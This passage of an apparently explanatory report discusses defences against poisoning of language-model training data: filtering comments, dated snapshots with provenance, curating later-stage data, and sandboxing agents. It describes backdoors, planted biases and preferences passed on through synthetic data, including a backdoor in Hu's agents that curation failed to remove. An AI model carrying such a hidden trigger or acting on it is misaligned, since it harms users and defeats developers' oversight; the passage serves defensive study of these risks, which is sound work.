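- Strip comments from pages, or filter them separately from the main text.
- Give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
- Compare successive copies of a page and treat newly added user content as riskier.

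Removing all comments from the training data would prevent poisoning through them, but it would also discard useful discussions. Comparing copies of a page from different times is less effective, because most new comments are honest and an attacker's comment stops being new after a while. Website owners can also help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post and removing repetitive comments.

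A fixed snapshot with checksums has the same limits as the hashes for image datasets, but it gives the defender time. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poison first, while the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards and adapt. A signature generator in 2006 had minutes to respond to a worm, whereas a developer who keeps the exact training data can search it again years later with a better filter, or trace a newly discovered behaviour to its source. If the records also show where each document came from, a developer who finds one poisoned page can look for others from the same site.

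Curating the data for later training keeps outsiders from poisoning stages where a hundred examples can be enough. It also removed most of the bias that Graf's team had planted in pretraining, though not the backdoor in Hu's agents. Developers often have another model write some of this data. Records of the data's origin should include that model, because *Phantom Transfer* shows that a model's answers can pass on a preference even when each one looks harmless.

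Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, allow only approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. Newsome and colleagues had favoured a similar approach to worms. These measures can stop an agent from downloading and running a stranger's program, whatever the trigger. They help less when an agent writes subtly insecure code, and not at all when a chatbot recommends one company over another.
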